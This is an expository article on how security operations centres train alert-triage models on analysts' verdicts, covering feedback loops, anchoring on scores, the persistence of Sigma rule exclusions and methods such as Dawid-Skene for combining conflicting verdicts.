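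A SOC is better placed than a court here. A judge may react to something about a defendant that no record contains, whereas AACT closes alerts based only on recorded inputs. Sophos also sets the probability that a closed alert goes to an analyst, so it could calculate the correct weights.

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead propose trusting the experts on cases that never get a label, wherever the experts are nearly unanimous. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. They used call workers' past decisions to estimate each referral's chance of leading to an investigation, and added those below 5% to the training data as harmless cases. This made no difference to overall performance on the real data. On partly artificial data, in which the workers were always right to dismiss such cases, it corrected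 a model that had performed badly on them.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared misconceptions to future work. If every analyst in a SOC dismissed the alerts from one distrusted detector, the method would add those dismissals to the training data as correct labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations of a related method. Selective labels reduced the accuracy of every model except one that predicted the human decision. The method based on experts' agreement did best in every scenario except the one that represents its known failure mode.

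### A category that stays closed

An invented example shows how a temporary lapse can become permanent. One category produces 1,000 alerts a month, of which 40 (4%) are real attacks. Rested analysts escalate 90% of the attacks, and tired analysts escalate 40%. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither group escalates any harmless alerts. The SOC closes any category whose recorded rate of attacks falls below 2%.

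| | Real attacks escalated | Recorded rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, analysts rested | 36 | 3.6% | 4 |
| Month 2, analysts tired | 16 | 1.6% | 24 |
| Month 3, analysts rested, category closed | 0 | None | 40 |

In month 3 the analysts are as good as they were in month 1, but they no longer see the alerts. No new verdicts arrive to raise the rate, so the category stays closed and the SOC misses all 40 attacks every month.

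A hit rate of 40% is pessimistic. The junior analysts in Eindhoven who worked without a written procedure judged 66% of attack alerts correctly, which would give a recorded rate of 2.6% and keep the category open. If the tired analysts wrongly escalated just 0.5% of harmless alerts, the recorded rate would be about 2.1%, which would also keep the category open. A SOC that trains its analysts to stop escalating harmless alerts could push some categories below the cut-off even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

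Sending 50 of the closed alerts to analysts each month would probably reveal the mistake. The chance that none of the 50 is a real attack is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, and the chance of this two months in a row is under 2%. But the auditors also have to recognise the attacks. If they are as tired as the analysts were in month 2, the chance that they escalate nothing is 0.984⁵⁰, or about 45%.

AACT is less drastic than this example because it scores individual alerts. An alert in a quiet category can still reach analysts if, for instance, they have just investigated the same user account. Turcotte and colleagues also describe the investigation rates as based on analysts' actions, which suggests that automatic closures do not count towards them. If closures counted as decisions not to investigate, each one would lower the rate that had justified it.

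When the model decides which alerts analysts see, the feedback loop can partly correct itself. Suppose analysts investigate 40 of 1,000 alerts in a category one month. The next month, the model closes 600 harmless ones, and analysts investigate 40 of the remaining 400. The investigation rate rises from 4% to 10%, so the model becomes more likely to send analysts alerts from that category. This works only as long as some alerts in the category still reach an analyst.

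### Runaway loops without any mistakes

In the closed-category example, tired analysts cause the problem. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues prove in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that a feedback loop can run away even when every observation is correct. In their model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to each area's recorded crimes. Any crime the officer discovers is added to that area's record. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the true rates are equal, each area's share of visits settles at a random level that depends on the initial records.

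Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of the police to the first area, but the simulation sent them all there. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but didn't remove it. The equivalent in a SOC would be customers' reports of attacks that the SOC missed. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate, but customers may never notice some attacks.

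Their solution is to discard a larger share of the crimes found in the area that police visit more. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there. In the simulations, the records then settled close to the true rates.

AACT avoids this problem because it uses rates, whereas the policing model uses counts. If analysts examine 900 alerts from one category and 100 from another, and 4% are real in both, they find 36 attacks in the first and four in the second, but the rate is the same. But rates become unreliable when analysts examine very few alerts from a category, and a hard cut-off can reduce that number to zero.

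### When analysts can see the score

Even when analysts see an alert, their verdicts may not be independent. AACT shows them a threat score from 0 to 10, along with the main reasons for it. In one example, an alert scored 9.2 largely because analysts had often investigated that category, both for the same customer and for others. If the score sways an analyst's verdict, an effect called anchoring, that verdict partly repeats colleagues' earlier ones, but AACT still counts it as new.

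Turcotte and colleagues report that the SOC notified customers noticeably faster after it adopted AACT, but they did not measure how the score affects verdicts. Microsoft did not measure this effect either in its account of Copilot Guided Response, which also shows analysts a recommendation. The size of the effect is therefore unknown in both systems.

Anchoring could also distort the audit. If analysts see a low score on the sampled alerts, they may dismiss some real attacks, and the true false negative rate would then be higher than 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues do not mention hiding the score on these alerts.

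*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. It proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data change only mildly when the model changes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Retraining no longer changes a stable model because it is already the best predictor of the data it helps to produce. But a different model might have lower error on the data that it would help to produce.

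One of their examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is how often the coin then lands heads. A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the inaccuracy. An exaggerated threat score could increase agreement with analysts in the same way, by pulling their verdicts towards it.

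How much harm anchoring does in the long run depends on how analysts use the score. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models outcomes as the sum of a stable part, which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. Applied to analysts who compromise between their own judgement and the score, this becomes:

recorded rate = (1 − w) × analysts' own rate + w × model's score

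If analysts decide by taking a weighted average of the model's score and their own judgment, anchoring on the score delays its correction but does not prevent it. Suppose analysts working alone would investigate 10% of the alerts in a category, but the model's score for them is 2%. If they give the score a weight of 80%, they investigate 3.6%. A model retrained on those verdicts gives a score of 3.6%, so next time they investigate 4.9%, then 5.9%, and after ten rounds 9.1%. With a weight of 50%, they would reach 9% after only three rounds.

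The outcome is worse if analysts add the score to their own suspicion. If they kept their full 10% and added half the score, retraining would settle at 20%, twice their own rate. If they followed only the score, their verdicts would contain no new information.

Hardt's results also require that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. A 5% cut-off would break this condition in our example. The category starts at 2%, so the SOC would close it at once and the gradual correction would never begin.

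A SOC could measure anchoring by hiding the score on a random selection of alerts. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing people who decide with and without AI help. With random assignment, the method can show which group classifies cases better even though many outcomes remain unknown. The verdicts analysts give without seeing the score would also be useful for training, because the model could not have influenced them directly.

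### Sending uncertain alerts to an analyst

AACT sends analysts the alerts most likely to deserve investigation. Learning to defer instead sends them the alerts the model is likely to misjudge. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a system, L2DHF, on two public datasets of network attacks.

Four classifiers vote on how serious an alert is, from "normal" to "critical". Another model, the deferral agent, then either accepts their answer or passes the alert to an analyst. It learns by gaining points when the analyst changes the classifiers' answer and losing points when the analyst confirms it. The simulation covered 12 weeks, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes of each hour to review them.

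On one dataset, UNSW-NB15, the system gave the wrong priority to 197 critical alerts, compared with 1,344 for the classifiers alone and 1,154 for a simpler system that deferred whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. On the other dataset, CICIDS2017, the deferral agent could process only 10% of alerts in the time available, so the system kept the classifiers' answers for the rest.

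The simulated analyst always gave the correct answer, which makes these results optimistic. L2DHF also stores each answer and applies it to later alerts with matching features, without consulting the agent or the analyst again. A wrong answer would therefore work like a mistaken exclusion. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that it would stay in the store with no chance to revise it. They suggest having several analysts check an answer before storing it, or having experts audit the store regularly.

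The rewards can also teach the agent to keep critical alerts from analysts. The agent gains nine points if the analyst changes the answer to "critical", loses five if the analyst confirms the classifiers' answer, and gets nothing for alerts it does not defer. Suppose the classifiers rate a group of alerts "normal", but 4% of them are critical. Deferring one earns an average of 0.04 × 9 − 0.96 × 5, or about −4.4 points, so the agent learns to defer none of them. A SOC that considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a needless review would want to see all of these alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues note that users can change the point values.

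The agent also makes some decisions at random to discover better choices, and these work a little like an audit sample. By the paper's formula, about 7% of its decisions were still random at the end of the 12 weeks. If a SOC eliminated these random decisions to save analysts' time, it would lose its only check on alerts the agent had learned to ignore.

### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to deal with missing verdicts is to let the model supply them. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested this on malware files. Each month, the system labels the new files whose predictions it is confident enough about, then retrains on them and the original human-labelled files. This can work when malware changes gradually, because last month's model is still right about most of this month's files and can learn their new features.

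A model that trains on its own mistakes can become more confident in them, which is called self-poisoning. One of the older methods that Alam and colleagues tested eventually flagged 92% of harmless files in a Windows dataset. ADAPT reduces the risk by requiring much more confidence to label a file harmless than to label it malware. On the APIGraph dataset of Android apps, the starting thresholds were 96% to 98% for "harmless" and 63% to 70% for "malware", depending on the type of model. ADAPT then adjusts them as the model's confidence changes.

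The scores below are for one type of model, XGBoost. They run from 0 to 100 and balance missed malware against false alarms.

| Dataset | No updates | Updates with own labels | Updates with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

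The model's own labels helped on all five datasets, but on the two Android datasets, where malware changed the most, they gave only about a third to a half of the improvement that true labels gave. The versions with true labels lacked some of ADAPT's other training techniques, which probably explains why ADAPT did better on EMBER. On APIGraph, the low threshold for labeling apps as malware led ADAPT to mislabel more and more harmless apps, especially after four years, and XGBoost's average false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 2.3%. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, describes a related theoretical result that repeated training on a mixture including earlier models' output stabilizes if that output is a small enough share of the mixture.

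SOC alerts would be a harder test. In the closed-category example, the model gives each alert a 1.6% chance of being an attack, so its 98.4% confidence that the alert is harmless would pass a 97% threshold. The system would label all 1,000 alerts harmless, including the 40 attacks, and the next model would be even more confident. AACT would at least leave the unseen alerts out of its training data.

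Alam and colleagues also combined ADAPT with human labels for the 50 files each month that the model was least sure about. Without ADAPT, labelling these files instead of 50 random ones raised the score from 62.5 to 81.3 on Drebin and from 79.2 to 88.7 on APIGraph. Adding the model's own labels raised it by only another 0.4 and 0.7 points. For a team that can label a few files by hand, choosing them well therefore mattered far more than self-labelling. But people never saw the files that the model confidently labelled harmless, so they could not correct its mistakes there.

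## Do wrong or outdated dismissals get corrected later?

When a model wrongly closes an alert or an exclusion wrongly suppresses one, analysts may never find out. Exclusions leave a better record, though, because public collections of detection rules keep every version of every rule. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced exclusions in the public Sigma collection from December 2016 to April 2026. They found 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

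### One exclusion, before and after

A typical example is a rule that flags changes to important Windows scheduled tasks, including those of Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. A maintainer edited it in December 2022.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert when | An account deletes or disables an important task | The same |
| Except when | No exception | The account belongs to a machine, not a person |

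Upgrading Defender removes its tasks and adds them again, so every upgrade had been causing a false alarm. The maintainer gave this reason in a comment but set no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

### How the study identified exclusions

The collection doesn't label revisions that add exceptions, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had to infer which ones did by comparing versions. They examined 8,234 revisions that changed the detection logic of 2,355 rules. They counted a revision if the rule gained exceptions without also gaining conditions that describe what to detect. The second requirement matters because a rule that starts watching for a new kind of event may need an exception to make the new part usable, and such a rule has become broader overall.

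In 503 of the 1,642 additions, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, such as one more program to ignore. A method that compares the structure of two versions would miss these additions.

Dhananjeyan checked 120 revisions by hand, without looking at the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 apparent additions that could be decided, 48 (83%) were real. If the same share holds for all 1,642, about 1,360 were real, and additions would still outnumber withdrawals by about 4.5 to 1 even if every withdrawal was genuine. The estimate that the method found 91% of all additions is less certain. The hand check found no missed additions among the revisions where the method detected no change, but only 13 of the revisions checked in that group could be decided, and they represent 5,861 revisions.

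Another 27 of the 120 revisions were impossible to classify from the text alone. Only one person rated the revisions, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed.

The imbalance is spread across many rules. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with, 37 with fewer and 41 with the same number. Growth of the collection doesn't explain the imbalance, since the average number of added exclusions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

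### How long exclusions last

An earlier study of the same collection, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), found 383 cases, in 216 Sigma rules, where one revision changed a rule's structure and the next changed it back. The median time to the reversal was 114.5 hours, just under five days, which could give the impression that maintainers correct their mistakes quickly.

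But this figure covers only changes that someone reversed, and it includes all kinds of structural change. Long and Evans looked at examples from a second collection, run by Splunk, and found that many were switches between two ways of writing the same condition, and one was apparently a typo.

Measuring only changes that were later reversed can be misleading. Suppose maintainers add 100 exclusions, remove ten after five days and never remove the other 90. The median time to removal would be five days, but that figure covers only the ten that were removed.

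Some of the exclusions still in force are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last three years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include such cases. The Kaplan-Meier estimate divides time into steps, calculates what share of the cases still under observation survived each step, and multiplies the shares.

For example, suppose maintainers remove ten of 100 exclusions in the first year, so 90% survive. Of the remaining 90, 40 are only a year old, so the second-year calculation leaves them out. Maintainers remove five of the other 50 in the second year, so 90% survive that year too. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 90% × 90%, or 81%. Counting the exclusions still in force would give 85%, which is too high because 40 of them have not yet been through a second year. The method assumes that maintainers will treat recent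 exclusions as they treated older ones.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran applied this to the 1,584 additions whose duration they could measure, of which 203 ended in a removal.

| Time since the exclusion was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

An exclusion that lasted one year therefore had about a 96% chance of lasting another two.

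The true figure could be somewhat lower or higher than 86.7%, although Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call it a lower bound. They detect a removal when a rule's number of exclusions falls back to its earlier level, so they can mistakenly count the removal of a different exclusion from the same rule. They can also miss a removal when a maintainer swaps one exclusion for another in a single revision, because the number stays the same and the old exclusion still counts as in force.

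### Do maintainers review the riskiest exclusions first?

An exclusion matters more when its rule is the only one covering an attack technique, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers revisit these exclusions sooner. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. The difference was not statistically significant.

The smaller group had only eight removals, so this is weak evidence that importance makes no difference. Maintainers probably didn't remove these exclusions at twice the usual rate, but the study can't rule out a rate one and a half times the usual. The people who wrote the rules also assigned the technique labels, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers judged coverage as of 2026, not when maintainers made their decisions.

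Some exclusions are also easier for an attacker to abuse than others. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest reviewing the broad, easily abused ones first, since nobody has time to review them all.

### Why exclusions are easy to add and hard to remove

When an alert becomes noisy, someone has the task of adding an exclusion. That person has the alert on screen, knows what caused it and can stop it by adding a line or two. Nobody is responsible for removing the exclusion later, and anyone who tries has to work out what it was for, whether the cause still exists and whether anything has come to depend on it.

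Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions also remove the usual reason for a review. Analysts reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and an excluded event raises none. The rule still fires on other events, so it appears to be working.

They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing. About 76% of the removals came within a year, when people were more likely to remember the original decision. But the same pattern would appear if a few exclusions were mistakes that someone soon caught and nearly all the others were right.

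Long and Evans's results also suggest that false alarms prompt much of the work on rules. They used GPT-5 to classify the purpose of each change. The median gap between successive fixes for false alarms on the same Sigma rule was 32 days, compared with 125 days between successive changes that broadened a rule's coverage.

Maintainers broadened coverage in 3,289 revisions, or 41% of those classified. Since only 304 revisions removed exclusions, most of the broadening must have come from detecting additional activity. So maintainers can revise a rule regularly for years without removing its old exclusions.

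### An old exclusion may still be right

The Defender exclusion remains useful as long as upgrades remove and restore scheduled tasks, so its age doesn't make it wrong. The 86.7% is not an error rate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran acknowledge that they can't identify wrong exclusions, because whether an activity is harmless depends on the organisation.

Software developers have a similar practice that is easier to check. When a tool warns them about a possible problem in their code, they can add a comment that suppresses the warning. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,873 such suppressions in ten open-source projects and found that 952 (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. In many cases a developer had probably fixed the problem and forgotten to remove the comment.

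A suppression that hides no warnings today can still do harm later by hiding new ones. Hu and colleagues tracked 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that came to hide additional warnings, at least 184 in total, that developers may never have meant to suppress. Six of the 59 had previously hidden nothing.

Most of these suppressions concern matters such as naming conventions, so half is not a good estimate for security exclusions. But a SOC could use the same method by running a rule without its exclusions on recent logs and counting how many events each exclusion hides. An exclusion that hides nothing for a year is a good candidate for removal, since removing it would probably add little noise. Someone would still have to examine a few of the events that active exclusions hide, because the count can't show whether they are harmless.

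A public collection also differs from a working SOC, which can find out when its own company retires a program. Sigma's maintainers receive reports from many organisations and can't know when the last of them stops using a program, so they have good reason to keep an exclusion. One Sigma rule has a very broad exclusion and a comment with instructions for users to replace it with exclusions for the specific programs they run. The broad exclusion has been in the public version for three and a half years, but nobody knows how many users narrowed their own copies.

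Some evidence suggests that SOCs behave similarly. Vermeer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at companies that run security for others. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran summarize the interviews as showing that these companies routinely add exclusions and seldom revisit them. No known study has measured how long exclusions last inside a SOC.

### Exclusions with an end date

One remedy is to make exceptions expire unless someone renews them. Microsoft does this in part of Sentinel, a product that collects logs and raises alerts. An exception that an analyst creates from a false alarm expires after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a later time. Sentinel still creates the matching incidents but closes them automatically and records the reason, so someone can later check which incidents the exception closed.

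Engineers can instead write the exception into the detection rule. Microsoft describes these exceptions as more detailed and permanent. The rule then raises no alert for the excluded activity, which leaves much less to check.

Expiry dates help only if someone reconsiders each exception when it expires. In 2021, Microsoft's Defender for Cloud gave every suppression rule an expiry date, but *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021), a post by a Microsoft employee, offered a tool for renewing them in bulk. When rules are about to expire, the tool emails a designated person, who can choose "Extend All" or "Do Nothing". This is convenient when a planned security test runs three weeks longer than expected. But someone can't use the email to keep nine rules and drop the tenth, and extending all ten is the easiest way to avoid new noise.

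Another approach is to assign the removal of an exception from the start. Marie Curie's *Process*, a procedure from the UK charity, covers a Sentinel rule that raises an alert when a firewall's logs stop arriving. Before planned work on a firewall, the security team puts two dates in its calendar, one for adding the exception and one for removing it. This works well because planned work has a known end. An exception for backup software would be harder to schedule this way, since few people could say in advance when a company will stop using the software.

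A tool can also prompt people to remove suppressions that no longer do anything. *RFR* (Cobbs, 2026), a request for code review, proposed that the Java compiler warn developers about suppressions that have no effect.

### Do retrained models forget old dismissals?

A retrained model can lose an old verdict when the data containing it expire, whereas an exclusion in a rule stays until someone edits it. AACT's investigation rates, for example, cover only the past day, week or month. Turcotte and colleagues also tried a 60-day rate but dropped it because it was so similar to the 30-day rate.

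Suppose analysts normally investigate 10% of the alerts in a category, but wrongly dismiss all of them for one week. If the daily number of alerts stays constant, the one-day and seven-day rates fall to 0 and the 30-day rate falls to about 7.7%. Once the analysts go back to investigating 10%, the one-day rate recovers within a day, the seven-day rate within a week and the 30-day rate within a month, even if nobody finds the mistake or remembers why it happened.

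This works only if analysts keep seeing alerts from the category. AACT treats a missing rate as 0, so losing the record of a dismissal doesn't make the system more cautious, and losing the record of a real attack can lower the rate. The sample of closed alerts that Sophos sends to analysts is therefore important for correcting wrong dismissals as well as for measuring errors.

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response keeps old verdicts in its training data for longer. The models that recommend verdicts and actions, such as isolating a device, were trained on up to 180 days of data (Freitas and colleagues, 2024). An old verdict can still affect the models after its record is too old to be included. If a model learns to recommend "benign" and analysts accept the recommendation, their new verdicts repeat the old one in records recent enough to train on.

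A short memory can be less safe than a long one. In the earlier example of a category that stays closed, one month with tired analysts was enough to close it. If the recorded rate of attacks had been averaged over six months, with five normal months at 3.6% and one bad month at 1.6%, it would have been about 3.3%, and the category would have stayed open. But the same long memory would slow recovery from an error that had lasted for months.

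Some systems let analysts correct old labels, but the model may not retrain on the corrections. The detector in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, for example, retrains only if its accuracy falls below 90%. If it agrees with 95% of the stored labels in each category and analysts then correct 1% of the labels in each, agreement falls to about 94%. The detector does not retrain, so it keeps making the mistakes the analysts corrected.

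Analysts also have fewer occasions to correct a dismissal than an escalation. At Sophos, an alert that analysts investigate usually gets its final label only after a review with the customer, while a dismissed alert gets its label immediately, so needless escalations are much more likely to be rechecked than missed attacks. The antivirus labels in Miller and colleagues' study improved over time because scanners kept re-examining the same files, but dismissed alerts get no such outside check. Sophos keeps each alert's label history, so it could measure how often analysts later reverse a dismissal.

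When a SOC uses both suppression rules and a model, the rules can undo the benefit of the model forgetting old dismissals. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts. A model that learns only from alerts gets no new examples of the activity such a rule suppresses, however often the SOC retrains it.

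## How should conflicting verdicts be combined?

A SOC that collects several verdicts on an alert has to turn them into one decision about the alert and one label for training. Researchers call this label aggregation, and the simplest method is to take the majority verdict.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that majority voting assumes everyone is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently. Suppose this is true of three analysts who judge the same 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks. Each catches 85% of attacks and clears 95% of harmless alerts. One analyst alone would escalate 85 attacks and 495 harmless alerts. A majority vote would escalate 94 attacks and only 72 harmless alerts.

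### When the majority is probably wrong

Even in this ideal case, the majority verdict on a particular alert can be more likely to be wrong than right. The table shows how many of the 10,000 alerts, on average, get a malicious verdict from none, one, two or all three of the analysts.

| "Malicious" votes | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.4 | 1.2 | 98% |
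| 2 | 32.5 | 70.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 1,340.2 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 8,488.0 | 0.004% |

If two analysts call an alert malicious and one calls it benign, the alert is probably harmless. Two analysts rarely mistake the same harmless alert for an attack, but harmless alerts outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so these mistakes still outnumber the real attacks that get the same split verdict.

We can get the same answer by starting with the odds of an attack before anyone looks, which are 1 to 99. A "malicious" verdict is 17 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless alert (85% against 5%), so each one multiplies the odds by 17. A "benign" verdict multiplies them by 15/95, or 0.158:

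odds of an attack = 1/99 × 17 × 17 × 0.158 = 0.46

Odds of 0.46 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.46/1.46, or about 32%. If attacks were as common as harmless alerts, the same three verdicts would give a probability of 98%.

At 32%, escalating the alert is still worthwhile if missing an attack is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless escalation. With the 1% threshold from the earlier examples, a SOC would escalate these alerts but not those with a single "malicious" vote.

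The SOC can escalate the alert and still label it for training as 32% likely to be an attack, so that the algorithm counts it as 0.32 of an attack and 0.68 of a harmless alert. Labeling it as simply an attack or harmless would discard that uncertainty, as Copilot Guided Response does when it records ties as true positives.

Another option is to use the share of votes as the probability, which would be 67% here. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* averages its voters' answers this way and describes the result as the label expected from a randomly picked voter. This measures opinion reasonably well but ignores how rare attacks are. The benchmark also keeps every individual vote so that other researchers can combine them differently. A SOC would benefit from doing the same, since it can't recover individual verdicts from a stored majority.

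### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The calculation above requires the prevalence and each analyst's error rates, which a SOC doesn't normally know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the verdicts alone. They were interested in patient records, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. For alerts, the method works like this:

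1. Give each alert a rough probability of being an attack, for example 100% if most analysts called it malicious and 0% if not.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate the prevalence. Also make a table for each analyst of how often they say "malicious" when the alert is an attack and when it is harmless.
3. Use the prevalence and the tables to recalculate the probability for each alert, as in the odds calculation above.
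4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". In our example, the majority vote initially treats every two-to-one alert as a certain attack. In the first set of tables, each analyst catches 79% of attacks and wrongly escalates 4.6% of harmless alerts, and 1.7% of alerts are attacks. These figures lower the probability that a two-to-one alert is an attack to 52%. The probability drops to 46% and 44% in the next two rounds and eventually settles at 32%, by which time the tables show the correct 85% and 5%.

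A full table for each analyst is more useful than a single score. Suppose a strict analyst escalates only 40% of attacks but just 0.1% of harmless alerts. At a prevalence of 1%, a "malicious" verdict from this analyst alone means an 80% chance of an attack, compared with 15% for one of the analysts in our example. But a "benign" verdict from the strict analyst leaves a higher chance of an attack than one from theirs. Weighted majority voting can't represent this difference because it gives each person only one weight.

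Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, tested a later version of the method on answers from volunteers who looked for exploding stars (supernovae) in telescope images. One group of volunteers almost always answered "not a supernova", and another almost never did. They combined the answers of 1,705 volunteers on 963 images and checked the results against detailed measurements of the light. The method ranked a real supernova above another object 98% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority vote and 74% for a weighted one. The task was easier than it would have been without any known answers, because the method was given the correct answers for four-fifths of the images and had to infer the rest.

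### What the method needs

Most SOC records contain only one verdict per alert, so there is nothing to compare. Two analysts judging every alert are not enough. Their verdicts form four patterns, which give three independent frequencies, but the method has five unknowns: two error rates for each analyst and the prevalence. Three analysts give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. The Eindhoven experiments collected only two verdicts per alert, and Moosmann and colleagues collected up to twelve per case but covered only six cases, so neither could provide reliable tables.

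The method also has to assume that most analysts do better than chance. Without this assumption, its estimates would fit the verdicts equally well if "attack" and "harmless" were swapped.

The rarity of attacks causes a more serious problem. Simpson and colleagues first selected volunteers who had judged at least 50 examples of each class, because tables based on fewer can be misleading. An analyst would have to judge about 5,000 alerts to see 50 attacks at a prevalence of 1%, and 650,000 at the Illinois SOC's rate of one in 13,000.

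Even when the correct answers are known, a catch rate estimated from a small number of attacks is very uncertain. If an analyst catches 17 of 20 attacks, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The false escalation rate is much easier to estimate, because every analyst sees plenty of harmless alerts. A SOC may therefore have a less precise estimate for missed attacks, the mistake it cares more about.

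### A test on security data

The best evidence from security is about antivirus products rather than analysts. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) combined the output of 103 products to identify each malicious file's family, meaning the group of files that derive from the same source code. On two test datasets, its tool was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous best tool.

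The tool uses a modified version of Dawid and Skene's method. With about 50,000 families, the tables for all the products would have taken up more than a terabyte of memory, so the tool stores only the parts it needs. A SOC with two or three verdicts to choose from would not have this problem.

Part of the improvement came from better handling of names, since one product calls "Andromeda" what another calls "Gamarue". The test started with files already thought to be malicious, so it didn't measure how well the method separates rare attacks from harmless alerts. Still, it shows that this kind of aggregation can work on a large collection of real security verdicts.

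### When analysts share a mistake

Some antivirus products use the same engine or copy one another's results, so Joyce and colleagues count matching answers from related products as one vote. They warn that products also agree for other reasons, which nobody understands well.

Analysts may share training, habits and tools, which can make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose all three analysts in our example have learned the same wrong rule and therefore escalate the same 1% of harmless alerts, though each still wrongly escalates 5% overall. About 100 harmless alerts now get three "malicious" votes instead of one, so the chance that a unanimous "malicious" verdict is correct drops from 98% to 38%. An alert with a two-to-one vote for "malicious" now has a 41% chance of being an attack, so a unanimous vote is slightly weaker evidence of an attack than a divided one.

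A shared habit of dismissing attacks is harder to notice. If all three analysts dismiss the same 10% of attacks, ten attacks end up among the roughly 8,500 alerts that nobody wanted to escalate, compared with an average of less than one when the analysts miss attacks independently.

With only three analysts, Dawid and Skene's method can't detect this, because it judges each analyst by the others' verdicts. It can even mark down the analyst who is right. In Moosmann and colleagues' load balancer case, three analysts disagreed with nine and may have been right, but the method would probably have treated their verdicts as errors.

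A SOC could follow Joyce and colleagues and count matching verdicts from closely related analysts as one vote. It would first have to decide which analysts count as related. Analysts on the same shift are an obvious choice, and so are those who saw the same model recommendation before reaching a verdict.

Adding AI systems as extra voters doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from AI annotators, but keeps its assumption that annotators err independently.

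### Analysts whose accuracy changes

Dawid and Skene's model gives each analyst one fixed table of error rates. If an analyst is careful in the morning and careless at night, the table will show an average that is wrong for both times of day.

In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) proposed a way to track each annotator's accuracy over time without knowing the correct answers. Their method keeps a set of weighted guesses about each annotator's current accuracy, adjusts the weights as labels arrive, and uses the resulting estimates to decide whom to ask next. They report that this produced better labels than asking everyone and taking the majority.

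But those tests relied entirely on simulation, according to *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014). The simulated annotators' accuracy drifted up and down at random in much the same way for everyone, but some of the real workers Jung and colleagues studied got steadily worse while others improved.

Jung and colleagues therefore estimated a separate pattern for each worker:

current state = c + φ × previous state + random variation

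A higher state means a higher chance that the next label is right. The constant c raises or lowers a worker's accuracy, and φ determines how much of the previous state carries over. Two workers may each get half their labels right, one by alternating between right and wrong and the other by starting badly and finishing well, but the model would make different predictions about their next labels.

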